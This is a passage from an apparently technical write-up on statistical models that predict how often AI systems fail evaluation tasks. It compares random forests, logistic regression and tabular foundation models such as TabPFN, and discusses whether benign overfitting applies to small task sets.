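| Boosted trees | 0.453 | 0.190 |
| Random forest | 0.475 | 0.130 |

The random forest performed best on familiar benchmarks but worst on new ones. Results varied widely between the 17 benchmarks (standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.26), so the exact ranking on new benchmarks is uncertain. Still, the forest's small advantage on familiar benchmarks is no reason to expect an advantage on new ones.

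Individual features show a similar pattern. With ridge regression, text length alone was a weak predictor, but it did about as well on new benchmarks (a correlation of 0.10) as on familiar ones (0.09). The correlation fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for numerical representations of the text, and from 0.19 to 0.14 for entropy from one language model. Adding entropy from more language models improved predictions on familiar benchmarks without a matching improvement on new ones.

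Sixty tasks are far too few to build a failure model, but they are enough to test whether a borrowed one transfers. The evaluator uses the borrowed model to predict all 60 tasks without any of their outcomes, then fits an intercept and a slope relating the actual outcomes to the predicted log-odds. A slope near 1 indicates full transfer, and a slope near 0 indicates none. If the predicted log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 across tasks, the standard error of the slope is about 0.2, which is small enough to distinguish full transfer from none, but not a slope of 1 from one of 0.7.

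The test is fair only if the bank contains no results from the target system on these tasks. It can include other systems' results on the same tasks when the goal is to predict how a new system will perform, but those results would make the assessor seem better at predicting performance on new tasks than it is.

### The case for flexible models

Simple models miss curved relationships and interactions that nobody thought to include. For example, the number of tools might matter only for tasks that need internet access. A random forest can detect this interaction without being given a term for it, but with a logistic regression the evaluator has to suspect the interaction beforehand and add the term.

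*Tabular foundation models* are meant to offer this flexibility even for small datasets. They are neural networks trained on millions of simulated tables. The user supplies a table of predictors and outcomes, much like a prompt, and the network returns probabilities for new rows without fitting any parameters to the user's data. Nearly all of the model's complexity therefore comes from other data, as it does with an assessor.

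Ebrahim compared three of these models with logistic regression using Firth's correction and a re-estimated intercept, and registered the comparisons and decision rules before the main simulation. The 48 core scenarios had 200 to 3,000 patients, event rates of 3%, 10% or 30%, and true relations that were straight, curved, interacting or asymmetric.

The strongest of the three, TabPFN-3.5, was equivalent to logistic regression in 44 scenarios and better in four, based on the average distance between predicted and true risk. Those four scenarios each had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. The margin for equivalence was so wide that even a perfect model would have counted as equivalent in 12 scenarios. Other measures show a clearer benefit in small samples. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, typical calibration slopes were 0.72 to 0.75 for logistic regression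 and 1.02 to 1.19 for TabPFN-3.5.

Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random, with 150 to 4,000 patients and 4 to 30 predictors. The three foundation models' predictions were clearly closer to the true risks than logistic regression's in 25% to 38% of the designs, and clearly further away in none. Most of the gains came in small samples with many predictors, which is the situation of an evaluator with 60 tasks. This is the best evidence here for flexible methods. However, Firth's correction shrinks coefficients only slightly, so any method that shrinks them more may achieve part of the gain.

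The foundation models also depend on settings users may never look at. One of them, TabICLv2, divides its log-odds by 0.9 by default, which makes predictions more extreme. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, only 8% to 13% of its models met the study's standard for calibration. Changing the divisor to 1.0 raised this to between 62% and 71%.

None of the simulated datasets had repeated measures. If the evaluator in the constructed example entered all 600 runs, a foundation model would probably treat them as 600 separate cases and give predictions that are too extreme. Entering one run per task instead would leave only 60 rows, well below the smallest sample Ebrahim tested. A foundation model is worth trying alongside a logistic regression, with whole tasks left out for validation, but this evidence doesn't justify relying on the foundation model alone.

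A more radical argument is that fitting noise need not be harmful. Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, including mislabeled ones, and yet predict new examples well. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*. If it applied to failure models, evaluators would not need to worry about degrees of freedom.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in linear regression with more predictors than observations. Many sets of coefficients then fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the set whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. This choice can predict well if the outcome depends on a few combinations of predictors that vary strongly between observations, while very many other combinations vary only a little. The fit spreads the noise thinly over these weak combinations, which have little effect on new predictions.

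With n observations and D equally weak combinations, where D is much larger than n, the weak combinations pass on noise to a new prediction with about n/D times the variance of the original noise, or 1.5% for 60 tasks and 4,096 combinations. But they also shrink the estimated effects of strong combinations, as a ridge penalty would. If a strong combination has variance v and the weak ones have total variance V, the fit keeps a fraction nv/(nv + V) of the strong combination's real effect. Keeping 90% requires v to be at least 0.15 × V with 60 tasks, but only 0.009 × V with 1,000.

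The constructed example doesn't meet these conditions. Its eight predictor parameters cannot fit 60 different failure rates exactly, and it lacks the thousands of weak combinations needed to absorb the noise. Representing each task description with 4,096 numbers could allow an exact fit, but the model would predict well only if the strongest combinations of those numbers described difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer kept only the strongest combinations of their text representations, and these had a correlation of just 0.11 with difficulty on familiar benchmarks. Such combinations probably reflect a task's subject more than its difficulty.

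Repeated runs also limit what a complex model can fit. If a task fails in seven of ten runs and the predictor values are the same in every run, no failure model that uses only those predictors can reproduce all ten outcomes. The closest fit is the task's observed failure rate, which is zero for the roughly 23 tasks with no observed failures. That estimate is too low even for those tasks, and a new task with a similar description would receive nearly the same estimate. Benign overfitting can leave a classifier right about which outcome is more likely, but a failure model also has to estimate the probability accurately.
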